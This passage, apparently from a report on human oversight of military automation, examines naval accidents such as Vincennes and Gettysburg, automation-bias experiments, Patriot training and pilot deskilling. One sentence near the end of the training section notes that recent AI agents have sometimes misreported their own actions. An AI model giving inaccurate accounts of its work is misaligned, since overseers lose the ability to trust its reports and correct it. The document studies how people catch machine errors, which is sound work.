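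### USS Vincennes and the correct data

On July 3, 1988, the US cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airport. About seven minutes later, the ship shot down the airliner with two missiles, killing 290 people.

The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) found that the ship's Aegis system showed the plane climbing steadily from takeoff and sending only a Mode III identification code, which civilian and military aircraft both use. Aegis did not label the plane civilian, so the report supports only part of the common account, repeated by Kahn and colleagues, that the system identified the aircraft as civilian and the crew did not take this in. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs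 of Staff, pointed out that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft. Sailors did that themselves. One entered the track as "unknown assumed enemy" because a standing order required this for every track that came out of Iran, and another later tagged it as an F-14 fighter.

The F-14 tag came from equipment that was easy to misread. An operator could query an aircraft's identification signal on a separate small display, but had to move the query area by hand to follow the aircraft. The operator selected the airliner as it took off from Bandar Abbas, then left the query area over the airport for almost 90 seconds. During that time the display showed a military code that the Navy associated with Iranian F-14s, probably from an aircraft still on the ground. The main Aegis computer, which matches signals to tracks, never linked that code to the airliner. The crew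 therefore believed the wrong one of two machine readings, rather than simply rejecting the machine's output.

The altitude reports are harder to explain. In the last 20 to 30 seconds before the captain decided to fire, a petty officer reported that the plane was descending, although it was climbing and his own console should have shown that. The large screens that the captain relied on could not display altitude. The captain's air defense adviser could have checked the reports by glancing at the console in front of him, but he passed them on. Navy medical experts suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which people who are sure they know what is happening unconsciously misinterpret new data to fit that belief.

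There may also have been confusion over track numbers. The airliner's original number, 4474, was reassigned to a friendly aircraft more than 100 miles away while the airliner was still in flight, and one console operator briefly selected that aircraft. The investigators ruled out a mix-up in the data link between ships but never fully explained the altitude reports.

The ship's data tapes provided the best proof that the reports were wrong, although sailors on another US ship also saw the plane climbing. One supervisor remembered the plane at 7,800 feet when the missiles hit. It was at 13,500 feet, and it passed through 7,800 feet about half a minute later, as it fell. If investigators had relied only on the memories of the *Vincennes* crew, they might well have concluded that the plane was diving toward the ship.

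### Checks that could not settle the question

The crew of *Vincennes* tried to check what they were seeing by sending repeated radio warnings. More than half went out on a military frequency, and commanders had already told arriving ships that neither Iranian nor commercial aircraft would answer on it. The rest went out on the international distress frequency, which the investigators thought the airliner's pilot was probably too busy to monitor during the climb. The crew treated the silence as a sign of hostility, but it was very weak evidence because an airliner was about as likely as a fighter to stay silent.

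A sailor also looked for the flight in the published schedule but did not find it. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* attributes this partly to the darkness of the combat information center, the room where the crew directs the ship in combat, and to the time difference between Bandar Abbas and Dubai. The flight was also 27 minutes late.

Several people could have stopped the engagement. One officer jumped up and told the captain that the plane might be a commercial aircraft, and the captain raised a hand in acknowledgment. The regional commander approved the engagement by radio, on condition that the ship warn the aircraft first, but he had no way to verify what the ship reported. In the 1991 Gulf War, a second person's approval failed in the same way. According to GAO, the congressional audit agency, an Apache helicopter commander misidentified the location of his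 targets, and the ground commander authorized an attack based on that error. The helicopter's missiles killed two American soldiers.

Aegis required several human actions before it would fire. One operator pressed a button more than 20 times to request a guidance radar for the missiles, while the officer who had to authorize it pressed the wrong buttons. These safeguards can prevent an accidental launch, but they did not prompt anyone to recheck the altitude.

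The crew of the frigate *Sides*, about 18 miles away, was watching the same aircraft. Its captain judged that the plane was not a threat, and two of its sailors recognized it as a regular flight. They recalled telling the officer in charge of the ship's weapons, who did not remember hearing it, and nothing in the investigation indicates that their view reached *Vincennes*. The *Sides* crew had an easier job, since their ship was not in a gun battle and the plane was not flying toward it. But their conclusion shows that it was possible to read the evidence correctly in the time available.

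### What the Vincennes crew had practiced

*Vincennes* had the Navy's highest readiness rating, and its crew had practiced against simulated air attacks. In May 1988, they picked out 17 attacking aircraft from ordinary traffic near the Philippines. But they relied mainly on encrypted Mode 4 replies, which airliners don't send, so the exercise prepared them poorly for recognizing an airliner. The ship had also missed two exercises designed for the Middle East because the Navy deployed it early. The investigation recommended that live missile exercises include drones that fly like airliners.

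The senior officers who reviewed the case disagreed about how much the crew's errors mattered. General George Crist of Central Command thought the false report of a descent "may have been pivotal." Crowe doubted it, because the captain would have had to treat any unidentified aircraft closing on the ship as a possible attacker. If Crowe was right, training the crew to read their consoles better would probably not have saved the plane, and the order to presume tracks hostile was a bigger problem. Crist told his command to correct that order.

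The captain's behavior somewhat supports Crist's view. He had permission to fire at 20 miles but held off because the ship had detected no radar signals of the kind a fighter might emit. He might also have waited if he had been told that the plane was climbing.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, found no negligence by anyone in the Navy. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* reports that the air defense adviser was the only officer faulted, for not verifying what he told the captain. But the secretary of defense directed that an administrative censure be withdrawn, according to a Department of Defense memorandum. Crowe held Iran mainly responsible for letting an airliner fly into a battle. Because the American military was judging its own conduct, its technical findings, which rest mainly on the tapes, deserve more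 confidence than its allocation of blame.

### USS John S. McCain and the wrong console

The crew of the destroyer *John S. McCain* lost control of their ship with no enemy or false track involved. Before dawn on August 21, 2017, the ship was approaching Singapore through heavy traffic. The captain saw the helmsman struggling to manage steering and speed together, so he ordered the team to transfer throttle control to a neighboring console. According to the Navy's investigation, published that November, the crew accidentally transferred steering control too. When the wheel had no effect, the helmsman reported a loss of steering.

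The steering still worked from the other console. When control moved there, the rudder went to center. The ship had needed a little right rudder to hold its course, so it began to drift left. The captain ordered the ship to slow down. The two throttles were not linked, and for just over a minute the sailor operating them slowed only the left propeller, which made the ship turn left faster. The crew regained control of the steering about three minutes after the helmsman's report, too late to avoid the tanker *Alnic MC*. Ten sailors died in the collision.

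This crew noticed the problem almost immediately and acted quickly, so more vigilance would not have helped much. But they misdiagnosed it, thinking the equipment had broken when they had moved the control elsewhere. Their attempt to slow down then made the turn worse.

Training probably could have prevented this. The Navy found that several people on the bridge did not know the basics of transferring steering between consoles. Some had come temporarily from the cruiser *Antietam*, which had different controls. Even the senior officer responsible for training standards did not generally understand the transfer procedure, which made certification weak evidence that a sailor could do it.

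The captain pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty. The National Transportation Safety Board also investigated, because the accident involved a civilian tanker. In 2019 it gave the probable cause as a lack of effective oversight by the Navy, which had led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures. It also criticized the design of the ship's controls. The ship was in a backup steering mode that let one console take control without the other's agreement, and the board thought the touch-screen controls had made errors more likely. The Navy decided to bring back physical throttles.

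### USS Gettysburg and the missing replies

The most recent shipboard accident more closely resembles the Tornado shootdown. In December 2024, aircraft from the carrier *Harry S. Truman* were returning from strikes on the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen. The Houthis had responded with drones and missiles. The crew of the cruiser *Gettysburg*, which was in charge of the carrier group's air defense, mistook two returning F/A-18s for anti-ship missiles and fired at both within about a minute. The first jet's crew ejected before the missile hit. The second missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind its target.

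Two systems that should have marked the jets as friendly had been failing for weeks. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been down for about three hours that evening. The ship's equipment for reading IFF (identification friend or foe) signals was also unreliable. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes intermittent faults that left old signals on the screen or failed to match replies to the right tracks. The crew believed that all friendly aircraft had landed, and they tagged the two jets as "unknown."

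Sailors had seen these faults before, but those on watch did not know that IFF was not working at the time. A missing reply is much weaker evidence of a missile when IFF is failing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 friendly jets return for every missile that arrives. If IFF misses one friendly jet in 100, a track that doesn't reply has about an 83 percent chance of being the missile. If IFF misses half of the friendly jets, the chance falls to about 9 percent. A crew would have other evidence too, such as speed and altitude. But even an operator who reasons perfectly about a missing reply will go badly wrong without knowing whether IFF is working.

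Breaking Defense (2025) reports that investigators faulted people throughout the chain of command for missing red flags, not voicing concerns and relying too heavily on the ship's technology. They put most of the blame on the captain, who they said had poor awareness of the situation. They concluded that his decision to fire was wrong given all the information available to him.

People outside the ship could also have intervened. Someone in one of the jets radioed, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain could have ordered a cease-fire but did not do so for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement. That was far too late to prevent the second launch, though an order in the first few seconds might have.

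The strike group had not practiced together enough. *Gettysburg* had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with it and took no part in planning that day's strikes. One official complained that the group's joint training had moved from task to task without a chance to learn from what went wrong. Sailors who are individually qualified but have not practiced together may still not know which aircraft are due back, or whom to ask.

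The Navy's response suggests that it saw problems beyond the crew. It found the IFF fault, which also affected other ships, has spent more than $55 million correcting flaws in Aegis, and started 15 training initiatives. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he had failed to assess the group's accumulated risk properly, and that doing so would have encouraged a more questioning attitude. Even crews trained to know that IFF sometimes fails still need someone to tell them when it is failing.

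### When the operator cannot reach the machine

Operators of uncrewed vehicles may understand exactly what is wrong and still be unable to stop it. In August 2025 Reuters reported on two accidents in US Navy tests of drone boats. In one, off California, a boat stalled and another ran into it and vaulted over its deck. In the other, a drone boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the water. The captain survived. A person familiar with the tests blamed a mix of software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and outside autonomy software.

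The Navy does not appear to have published an investigation of either accident, so it is unclear what the operators saw or whether anyone had a working way to stop the boats. The towing accident suggests that an operator at a console isn't always the person who most needs a stop control, since the captain of the support boat was much closer to the danger.

Aircraft that lose their control link are a clearer example. In August 2010 a Navy Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, lost its link during a test flight in Maryland and flew into restricted airspace near Washington. It should have returned automatically, but a software fault prevented that. Operators regained control by switching to another ground station. In September 2009 the US Air Force lost control of an armed Reaper drone over Afghanistan and sent a crewed aircraft to shoot it down because it was about to leave Afghan airspace.

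Both interventions worked, but they depended on the operators having another way to reach the aircraft or a way to destroy it, rather than on anyone spotting a subtle error. When a vehicle loses its link, the most important decision is usually the one engineers made earlier about what it would do on its own. Even a cautious choice can cause trouble. In a May 2025 test described by The Wall Street Journal, more than a dozen Navy drone boats rejected their commands and shut down to idle as a safety measure, which left them motionless and a hazard to other vessels.

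### Four kinds of failed intervention

These accidents are hard to sort into types, partly because several things went wrong in each. The table shows the best fit for each type and includes the 2003 Patriot cases.

| Failure | Best example | What people needed |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly trusting the machine | *Gettysburg*; the Tornado | A warning that identification was unreliable at that moment, and another source to check |
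| Wrongly distrusting the machine | *Vincennes*, but only loosely | Altitude on the main screen, and the habit of checking a colleague's report against the console |
| Misunderstanding the mode | *John S. McCain*; the F/A-18 in 2003 | Practice with changes of mode, and an unmistakable sign of what was in control |
| Having no usable control | The Fire Scout and the Reaper | A second link, or automatic behavior that was safe without one |

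*Vincennes* is only loosely an example of overriding a machine, because nobody seems to have decided that Aegis was wrong. The crew trusted one another's reports and did not look at the system's data. Telling them to trust the computer more might not have helped, since the system already listed the plane as "assumed enemy." It would have been more useful to teach them to distinguish what the sensors had measured from what a person had typed in.

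The Patriot crews' misplaced trust and confusion over modes also appear in naval accidents. But a course built only around Patriot would teach people to question the computer without preparing them to question one another, which the crew of the *Vincennes* most needed to do. It would be even less useful to an operator whose drone no longer responds to commands.

Training would probably have helped most on *John S. McCain*, where the crew lacked basic knowledge that would have been easy to teach. On *Gettysburg* it could have solved only part of the problem, because the crew also needed working equipment and current information about its faults. Training also cannot enable an operator to send a command over a link that is down.

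Inquiries into one error can also make crews more likely to commit another. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet mistakenly hit the US frigate *Stark* with two missiles, killing 37 sailors, and the ship never fired back. The US military then clarified its rules to emphasize that captains did not have to wait to be shot at before firing. That was a reasonable response to *Stark*, but it may have made captains more willing to fire. The captain of *Vincennes* had *Stark* in mind when his ship shot down the airliner less than 14 months later.

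### The interventions nobody investigates

All this evidence is seriously biased because armed forces investigate crashes and deaths but have much less reason to investigate a crew that doubted a display, checked it and held fire. Accident reports can therefore show how intervention fails but can't be used to estimate how often it does.

According to the *Vincennes* investigation, US forces in the Gulf challenged aircraft by radio 150 times in the month before the shootdown. Of these, 125 were challenges to Iranian military aircraft and two were to airliners. None is known to have ended in a shootdown. Some of the aircraft may never have looked threatening, but in other cases crews probably resolved real doubts correctly, and nobody studied how they did it.

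An encounter can become dangerous even when no one fires. On June 8, 1988, the crew of the frigate *Halyburton* told a British Airways flight approaching Dubai to turn, and the turn brought it close to another airliner. The incident is on record because Dubai's air traffic controllers formally protested.

The *Gettysburg* case also includes an unexplained success. The crew targeted a third F/A-18 that night but did not fire at it. Air Force Times and TWZ describe in detail how the crew came to fire at the other two jets, but neither explains why they did not fire at the third.

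## Can training teach people to notice that a system is wrong?

When a computer rarely errs, even an operator who is good at spotting errors can veto far more correct decisions than wrong ones. If the computer makes 10,000 engagement decisions and gets 10 wrong, an operator who catches 80 percent of the errors and vetoes only 5 percent of the correct decisions will stop 8 errors and about 500 correct actions. In air defense, some of those 500 would have been shots at real missiles. The operator does more good than harm only if letting an error through is, on average, more than about 60 times as bad as stopping a correct action.

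These numbers are invented, but the problem is general. A force is unlikely to field a system that errs often, and when errors are rare, even a slight tendency to veto correct decisions produces many more wrong vetoes than right ones.

A course can help people catch more errors just by making them more suspicious. In signal detection theory, the standard way to analyze judgments like these, how well someone can tell errors from correct decisions is separate from how readily they object. An equally able operator who objected more readily might catch 90 percent of the errors but, under the theory's usual assumptions, would also veto about 11 percent of the correct decisions.

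| Operator | Errors stopped, out of 10 | Correct actions stopped, out of 9,990 |
|---|---|---|
| Original operator | 8 | About 500 |
| Equally able but more suspicious | 9 | About 1,140 |
| Better at telling errors from correct decisions (catches 90 percent, wrongly vetoes 1 percent) | 9 | About 100 |
| Original operator, who checks a second source before vetoing | 7 or 8 | About 25 |

The last row is based on a second source that is assumed to be right 95 percent of the time and to fail independently of the computer. Checking lets slightly more errors through but avoids nearly all the wrong vetoes. So when there is time to check, teaching people to do so may do more good than teaching them to veto.

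Anyone evaluating a course therefore needs both figures. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) similarly treats overreliance and underreliance on AI in general as opposite failures that can both make results worse. But much of the research on training measures only whether people catch errors.

### Cadets and the public

*What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes its experiment as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. At West Point, the US Army's officer academy, 236 cadets looked at pictures of aircraft in May 2025 and decided whether each belonged to their own country or an adversary. They judged by the wing's taper, the shape of its tip and the shape of the tail.

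After five practice rounds with feedback, the cadets had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, an AI algorithm or a human analyst then suggested an answer, which could be right or wrong, and the cadets could keep or change their own. The comparison group was 702 people aged 25 or younger who had attended university and had done the same task in a 2022 survey across nine countries.

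The main analysis covers the easier rounds with AI advice, where people could see enough of the aircraft to work out the right answer. In these rounds, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9 percent of the time, and the public 9.0 percent. Both figures understate how often people followed bad advice, because they appear to count rounds in which the advice was right. Kahn and colleagues also looked at only the rounds with wrong advice, adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, and background and trust in AI. Cadets followed the wrong advice 8.3 percent of the time, less than half the public's rate of 18.2 percent.

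The two groups seemed equally prone to algorithm aversion. The paper classes 44.4 percent of the cadets' rounds and 45.1 percent of the public's as rejections of correct advice. But it defines following advice as switching to it, so anyone who kept their first answer seems to count as rejecting the advice, even if they already agreed with it. If the advice was right in about half of the rounds, people "rejected" it in about 90 percent of those rounds. Most of these rejections, or at least a large share, were probably cases where the person had agreed with the AI from the start.

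Cadets and the public may have differed despite the apparent tie. Cadets got 77 percent of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52 percent, barely better than guessing. If their first answers in the easier rounds were about as accurate as in practice, cadets rejected correct advice that contradicted them about half the time, and the public about four-fifths of the time. These estimates are rough, partly because the practice rounds had no time limit, but the published figures aren't enough to tell whether cadets were as averse to the AI as the public.

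More encouragingly, cadets responded to what the researchers told them about the source of the advice. They changed their answers in 8.5 percent of rounds when told that the source had "undergone extensive testing and training," and in 4.6 percent when told that testing was still under way. The public changed their answers at nearly the same rate in both cases (11.7 and 11.4 percent). People with calibrated trust should behave as the cadets did, although doing so did not help the cadets here because the researchers had randomized which advice was right.

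Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their study does not isolate the effect of West Point's training, which covers both combat and AI. People were not assigned to West Point at random, and the academy selects its students. The participants were volunteers, about 45 percent of the cadets invited. They also answered three years after the public did, when AI tools had become more common. Cadets knew more about AI, but in the adjusted analysis, background in AI did not predict who followed wrong advice. That makes it less likely that lessons about AI explain the difference between cadets and the public.

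The experiment also could not test errors of omission, because people who received no advice had no chance to revise their answers. An air defense operator has to notice a problem even when the computer raises no alarm, and the cadets never had to do anything like that.

The nine-country survey in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) suggests that a little training could make people too trusting. It covered about 1,000 adults in each country. People with the least background in AI had an estimated 20 percent chance of changing their answer after AI advice. The figure rose to 25 percent for people with more background, then fell to 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn's explanation is that beginners are wary, people who know a little are overconfident, and people who know a lot understand when to question the machine.

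If that is right, a two-hour introduction to AI might make soldiers more inclined to follow bad advice. But the survey compared different people at one time rather than following anyone as they learned. It also counted switches to right and wrong advice together, so people with the most background may have judged the advice better or may just have been less willing to take it. Few of them were experts, since only 25 of the 9,016 respondents got both questions on a short AI quiz completely right.

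### Practicing with a system that fails

Experiments that give people different kinds of practice and then the same test are better evidence about training. Researchers at the Berlin Institute of Technology ran several with a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raises an alarm when something breaks, names the fault and proposes a repair. Participants can check the aid by calling up tank levels, flow rates and graphs, but they also have two other tasks to do at the same time.

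In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey taught engineering students to find faults by hand, then warned them all that the diagnostic aid could fail and that they should check it. About half the students practiced with an aid that missed two of ten faults, and the rest with one that worked perfectly. In the test, the aid handled nine faults correctly and missed the tenth. Among students who had practiced with the perfect aid, 80 percent failed to notice the miss in time, compared with 18 percent of those who had practiced with the faulty one.

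The effect is large, though it comes from only 23 people. It suggests that telling operators about a machine's limits does little by itself, since the warned students knew the aid could fail and mostly relied on it anyway. But one real miss seems to have been enough to teach them. When the aid missed another fault soon afterward, only 22 percent of them failed to notice, about the same as in the other group.

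Practicing with missed alarms did not help with a different kind of error. When the aid raised an alarm for the last fault but gave the wrong diagnosis, about 74 percent of the students accepted the diagnosis, with almost no difference between the groups. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, students who had practiced with wrong diagnoses checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but did not check the system more when the aid was silent. People seem to learn separately whether to believe an aid's advice and whether to worry when it gives none.

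Seeing an automated aid give a wrong diagnosis seems to help people catch a later one. In *Misuse of automation* (2010), Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey studied 88 students who had passed a test of finding faults by hand. They randomly assigned half to see the aid give a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. When it gave another at the end, 2 of these 44 students followed it, compared with 9 of the 44 who had seen no earlier failure.

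How long the benefit lasts is less clear, because most of the difference came from students who saw only five correct diagnoses before the final error. In that group, none of the 22 who had seen an earlier failure followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with 6 of the 22 who had not. After 20 correct diagnoses, it was 2 of 22 compared with 3 of 22. With groups this small, the benefit could have faded or the difference could be chance. Students who had seen an early failure still checked more of the relevant readings throughout the two hours (97 percent compared with 92 percent).

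Of the 11 students who followed the final wrong diagnosis, five had called up every reading they needed to see that it was wrong, but four of those five seemed to have taken in little of what they read. An instructor who grades a Patriot crew on whether it opens the right data page could therefore pass an operator who opens it but doesn't notice that the "missile" is flying at aircraft speed.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, concludes that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions." These results fit that conclusion if "prevented" means eliminated. But the Berlin experiments suggest that the right kind of practice can make some errors much less common, at least for a while, so training can be worthwhile for a force even if it doesn't eliminate the bias.

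### What failures teach about normal operation

Practicing with failures could also cause algorithm aversion. Neither Berlin experiment listed wrongful rejection of correct diagnoses among its measures, so it is hard to know whether the students got better at judging the diagnoses or just became more suspicious of them.

Other research shows that errors can make people less willing to use a tool. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), 577 people watched an AI tool draw diagrams, with errors in 10, 30 or 50 percent of them. People who saw more errors were willing to pay less to use the tool. That is a sensible response to an unreliable tool, but military instructors have to make errors more common in simulations, because trainees would hardly ever see one if the computer made only one error in 1,000 decisions. Trainees who get used to a computer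 that is wrong one time in five may then distrust a much better one in the field.

Instructors could reduce this problem by telling trainees how reliable the real system is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists accurate expectations of a system's performance as a possible remedy for automation bias. *Considerations for Adapting Training Technologies for Manned-Unmanned Teaming Operations* (Anania, Atkinson and colleagues, 2020), a paper from a US Navy training center, repeats earlier advice to combine instruction on how a system works with practice using it. That seems sensible, since the general warning had little effect in Berlin, but the paper does not test it.

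Teaching operators about a specific flaw should be more useful than giving them a general warning, because they learn when to be careful, but they may struggle to apply the lesson. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) examines whether people can learn the patterns in a language model's mistakes before they use it. Its results suggest that people do not easily match new questions to a description of the model's failures. A Patriot operator might remember that the computer sometimes mistakes descending aircraft for missiles, yet not recognize the track on the screen as a descending aircraft. Instructors would probably need to show many examples, including real missiles that look similar.

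The effort a check takes also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labeled data with help from an AI. They were less likely to correct its wrong suggestions when doing so took extra work. If a check takes six steps on a crowded console, redesigning the display so that it takes one may help more than drilling crews on all six.

### Teaching Patriot crews to handle hard cases

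The US Army Research Institute tried to give Patriot soldiers practice with difficult decisions they might otherwise not face for years. *Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer* (Graves, Blankenbeckler and Stallings, 2017) describes a desktop program with five modules, set in an imaginary mission in the southeastern United States. Soldiers see a series of simplified radar pictures and must identify tracks, rank threats, predict what the enemy will do and decide whether to fix a fault or keep fighting. They also select the facts that most influenced each decision.

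These problems often have no single correct answer, so the program compares a soldier's choices with the consensus of Patriot experts. For each option, it squares the difference between the soldier's ranking and the experts', then adds the squares. One option ranked three places off adds 9 points to the total, while three options each ranked one place off add only 3. Early modules explain the experts' reasoning after each decision. Later ones give less help and let poor decisions lead to disaster before the soldier can try again.

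Twenty soldiers at Fort Bragg, North Carolina, completed the program in an average of two hours and 13 minutes. They averaged 76 percent on the first module, 64 percent on the second, and between 42 and 53 percent on the last three. The scores fell because the problems became harder, so they don't show whether the program taught the soldiers anything.

The only evidence of learning comes from the soldiers' own ratings. After the training, they rated their skills in 11 areas, both before the training and now. They reported statistically significant gains in six areas, mostly related to setting priorities and anticipating events. Their average rating for countering misclassified tracks, the skill most relevant to the 2003 shootdowns, rose from 3.7 to 4.3 on a scale that went up to 7, which just missed statistical significance. Only six of the 20 soldiers said that their earlier Patriot training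 had always required them to analyze data to counter this kind of error.

The study had no control group and no later test on a Patriot console. Graves and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say whether the program improved decisions in operations.

The design also leaves out part of an operator's job. The program puts all the relevant data on one page, while a real Patriot operator has to find it through several switches and tabs. It also puts accuracy ahead of speed, which is a reasonable way to start because it lets soldiers concentrate on their reasoning. But in the F/A-18 shootdown, the crew fired before anyone opened the page that might have exposed the false track. A soldier who does very well in the program could still make that mistake.

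Using expert consensus as the standard gives novices access to reasoning that might otherwise take them years to learn, but it has a similar drawback. If the experts trust a faulty display, the program rewards soldiers for trusting it too. Some soldiers argued with the experts' answers, and one pointed out that a battery's own procedures could require a different answer. Graves and colleagues thought an instructor could turn such disagreements into useful discussions. This may be the best use of the program, because soldiers who have to defend a decision aloud also have to say what evidence would change their minds.

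### What Patriot soldiers think goes wrong

In *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems*, Drzymala, Graves and colleagues (2019) interviewed 29 Patriot crew members, trainers and evaluators about what makes supervising the system difficult, and had them rank eight problems by how much damage each could do to a mission. An incomplete understanding of how the system works ranked first, with an average score of 6.9 out of 8. Automation bias ranked second from last, with 3.0.

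Most soldiers said they would not just go along with the computer, because the Army had stressed the consequences so heavily in training. This may mean the reforms after 2003 worked, or it may reflect overconfidence, since people who rely too much on a machine usually don't realize it. Experienced warrant officers seemed more worried about automation bias than other soldiers, but the groups were too small for a meaningful comparison.

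Drzymala and colleagues suggest that automation bias can result from not knowing enough, which would reconcile the two rankings. An operator may accept a false track because nobody has explained that a maintenance fault is degrading the radar's ability to identify aircraft. Urging that operator to think critically would achieve little, since nothing on the display would raise doubt. Soldiers said they had learned much of what they knew about the system on their own, often on deployment, where they had time and access to the equipment.

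The researchers propose seven changes to training. One is to teach operators why the system behaves as it does, not just which settings to change. The researchers also want crews to talk through the indirect effects of their actions and to learn one another's jobs before they deploy. Another change is to measure supervisory skills directly. Evaluators often look at whether a crew destroyed the missile and protected friendly aircraft, but a crew can do both without checking anything if the computer happens to be correct.

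None of these proposals has produced results yet. Vigilance will be particularly hard to train, because Patriot crews may work for 12 to 24 hours at a time on deployment but rarely monitor the system for long periods in training. A two-hour exercise full of ambiguous tracks gives them practice in judgment, but very little in staying alert through an uneventful night.

### Whether practice carries over to new faults

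Soldiers will probably face faults that their training didn't cover, because an enemy can cause new ones and engineers won't have found every flaw before a system reaches the field. The Berlin experiments are discouraging because practice with missed alarms did not help people catch a wrong diagnosis from the same aid an hour or two later. The experiment that tested this had 23 participants, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit, but it gives no reason to expect a large one. Bahner and colleagues concluded that trainees need to experience failures of all the main functions of a system.

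Training crews on faults in every function would take a lot of work for a weapon that detects, classifies, identifies and engages targets. Faults can also combine, as they did in the F/A-18 shootdown. Ten kinds of fault can form 45 pairs, and a crew that has practiced with each fault separately might still fail when two happen together.

But it is partly good that the lessons were so specific. Students who learned that the aid could miss a fault did not start rejecting all of its output. If one bad experience made operators doubt every function of a weapon, they would veto many correct decisions, with serious consequences.

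Habits that don't depend on recognizing a particular fault seem more likely to carry over to new ones. An operator can ask what else should be true if the computer is right, then check for it using a source the same fault could not affect. If a track is a ballistic missile, another sensor might have detected the launch, and the track should keep moving like a missile. Recent AI agents have sometimes misreported their own actions, so an operator supervising one needs evidence from outside the system. Hawley and Mares had a similar aim when they recommended varied scenarios instead of copies of the 2003 accidents.

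To test whether such habits work, a force could train some crews on a list of known faults and others on checking and reasoning about causes, then give both groups a kind of fault that neither had practiced. Each crew should meet only one unannounced error in an otherwise ordinary simulator shift, because a test full of errors would keep everyone unusually alert. The shift should also include real missiles that look suspicious, so that evaluators can count wrong vetoes. With about 60 crews in each group, evaluators could measure a catch rate of 80 percent to within about 10 percentage points. The test would take a lot of simulator time, but this is the measurement a force most needs before it relies on operators to catch unforeseen errors.

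## Do operators lose the skills they need to take over?

A crew that can catch a false track on the day it qualifies may not be able to a year later, after hundreds of shifts in which the computer handled most of the tasks. People usually call this deskilling, but the word covers three problems. An operator can lose a skill through lack of use. A new operator may never acquire it because the machine was already doing the job. Or a force can decide that nobody needs the skill and stop teaching it. A refresher course can restore a faded skill, but it does little for someone who never had it, and a force that stopped teaching the skill long ago may have no instructors left to run the course.

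Taking over from a machine also requires several skills at once. An operator may have to control the machine by hand, read raw sensor data without the computer's labels, work out what has gone wrong, and judge whether force is justified. The physical part is often the easiest. In *Limits to Automated & AI-Controlled Military Systems*, Hagerott recalls that as a combat systems officer on an Aegis ship, he stopped the computer from firing by turning a key. Operators won't forget how to do that, but they may well lose the knowledge they need to decide when it's necessary.

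### Airline pilots without their automation

The best measurements come from airline pilots, who spend most of their working lives supervising an autopilot. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, with an average of nearly 18,000 flight hours, in a NASA simulator with different parts of the automation taken away.

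The pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact. In one condition they flew without an autopilot or flight director, the display that shows a pilot how to move the controls. Only two of the 16 said they ever practiced this way. Yet while arriving at the airport, they strayed off course on one of 48 assignments and missed seven of 48 assigned speeds. On autopilot, they never strayed off course and missed four speeds.

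In one phase of flight, the climb away from an abandoned landing, pilots did worse with partial automation than with none. They missed 12 of 32 assigned speeds when they steered by hand with the flight director and automatic throttle on, but only two when they did everything by hand. Taking over part of a task can therefore be harder than taking over all of it, perhaps because the person has to predict what the remaining automation will do.

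The pilots did much worse at the thinking that goes with flying. Casner and colleagues had them navigate by radio beacon without the flight computer, something none of them practiced on the job. They could still work the equipment, and 15 of the 16 tuned the beacon correctly, but they lost track of where they were and what came next. Seven misjudged the point for abandoning the landing by about two nautical miles or more, three descended below the minimum altitude, and six flew the wrong heading afterward. Only one pilot completed the exercise without an error.

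The researchers also switched off the system that warns of instrument failures and planted three faults.

| Fault | Pilots who said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed the fault | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One altimeter lagged | 16 of 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 strayed from their assigned altitude |
| One heading indicator was skewed | 15 | 10 | 9 | 6 strayed from their assigned heading |
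| Every airspeed reading was wrong | 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 set off the stall warning |

Nearly all the pilots noticed the faults, but they did much worse at the later steps of an override, diagnosing the problem and acting on it in time. All five pilots who didn't check another altimeter strayed from their altitude, but so did seven of the 11 who did check. When the airspeed readings were wrong, half the pilots set off the stall warning at least four times.

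These results probably overstate how well pilots notice faults in ordinary work, since people in an experiment expect trouble. They may also understate how well a real crew would do, because the second pilot was told not to point anything out. A bigger limitation is that Casner and colleagues tested the pilots only once. Without an earlier score, we can't tell how much skill the pilots had lost and how much they had never had. Three of the 16 did not report considerable training in puzzling instrument readings.

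### How fast skills fade

In a 1971 study that does have a baseline, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to proficiency, stopped them from flying, and tested them again four months later. According to Casner and colleagues, the pilots' ability to scan instruments and move the controls held up surprisingly well, but they got significantly worse at recalling procedures, picturing the aircraft's position and recognizing abnormal situations. One plausible reason is that each movement of the controls produces a response that prompts the next movement, whereas nothing prompts a forgotten step in a procedure. American rules reflect something like this difference. A pilot who hasn't flown for almost two years can still fly under visual rules without passengers, but loses the right to fly on instruments after six months.

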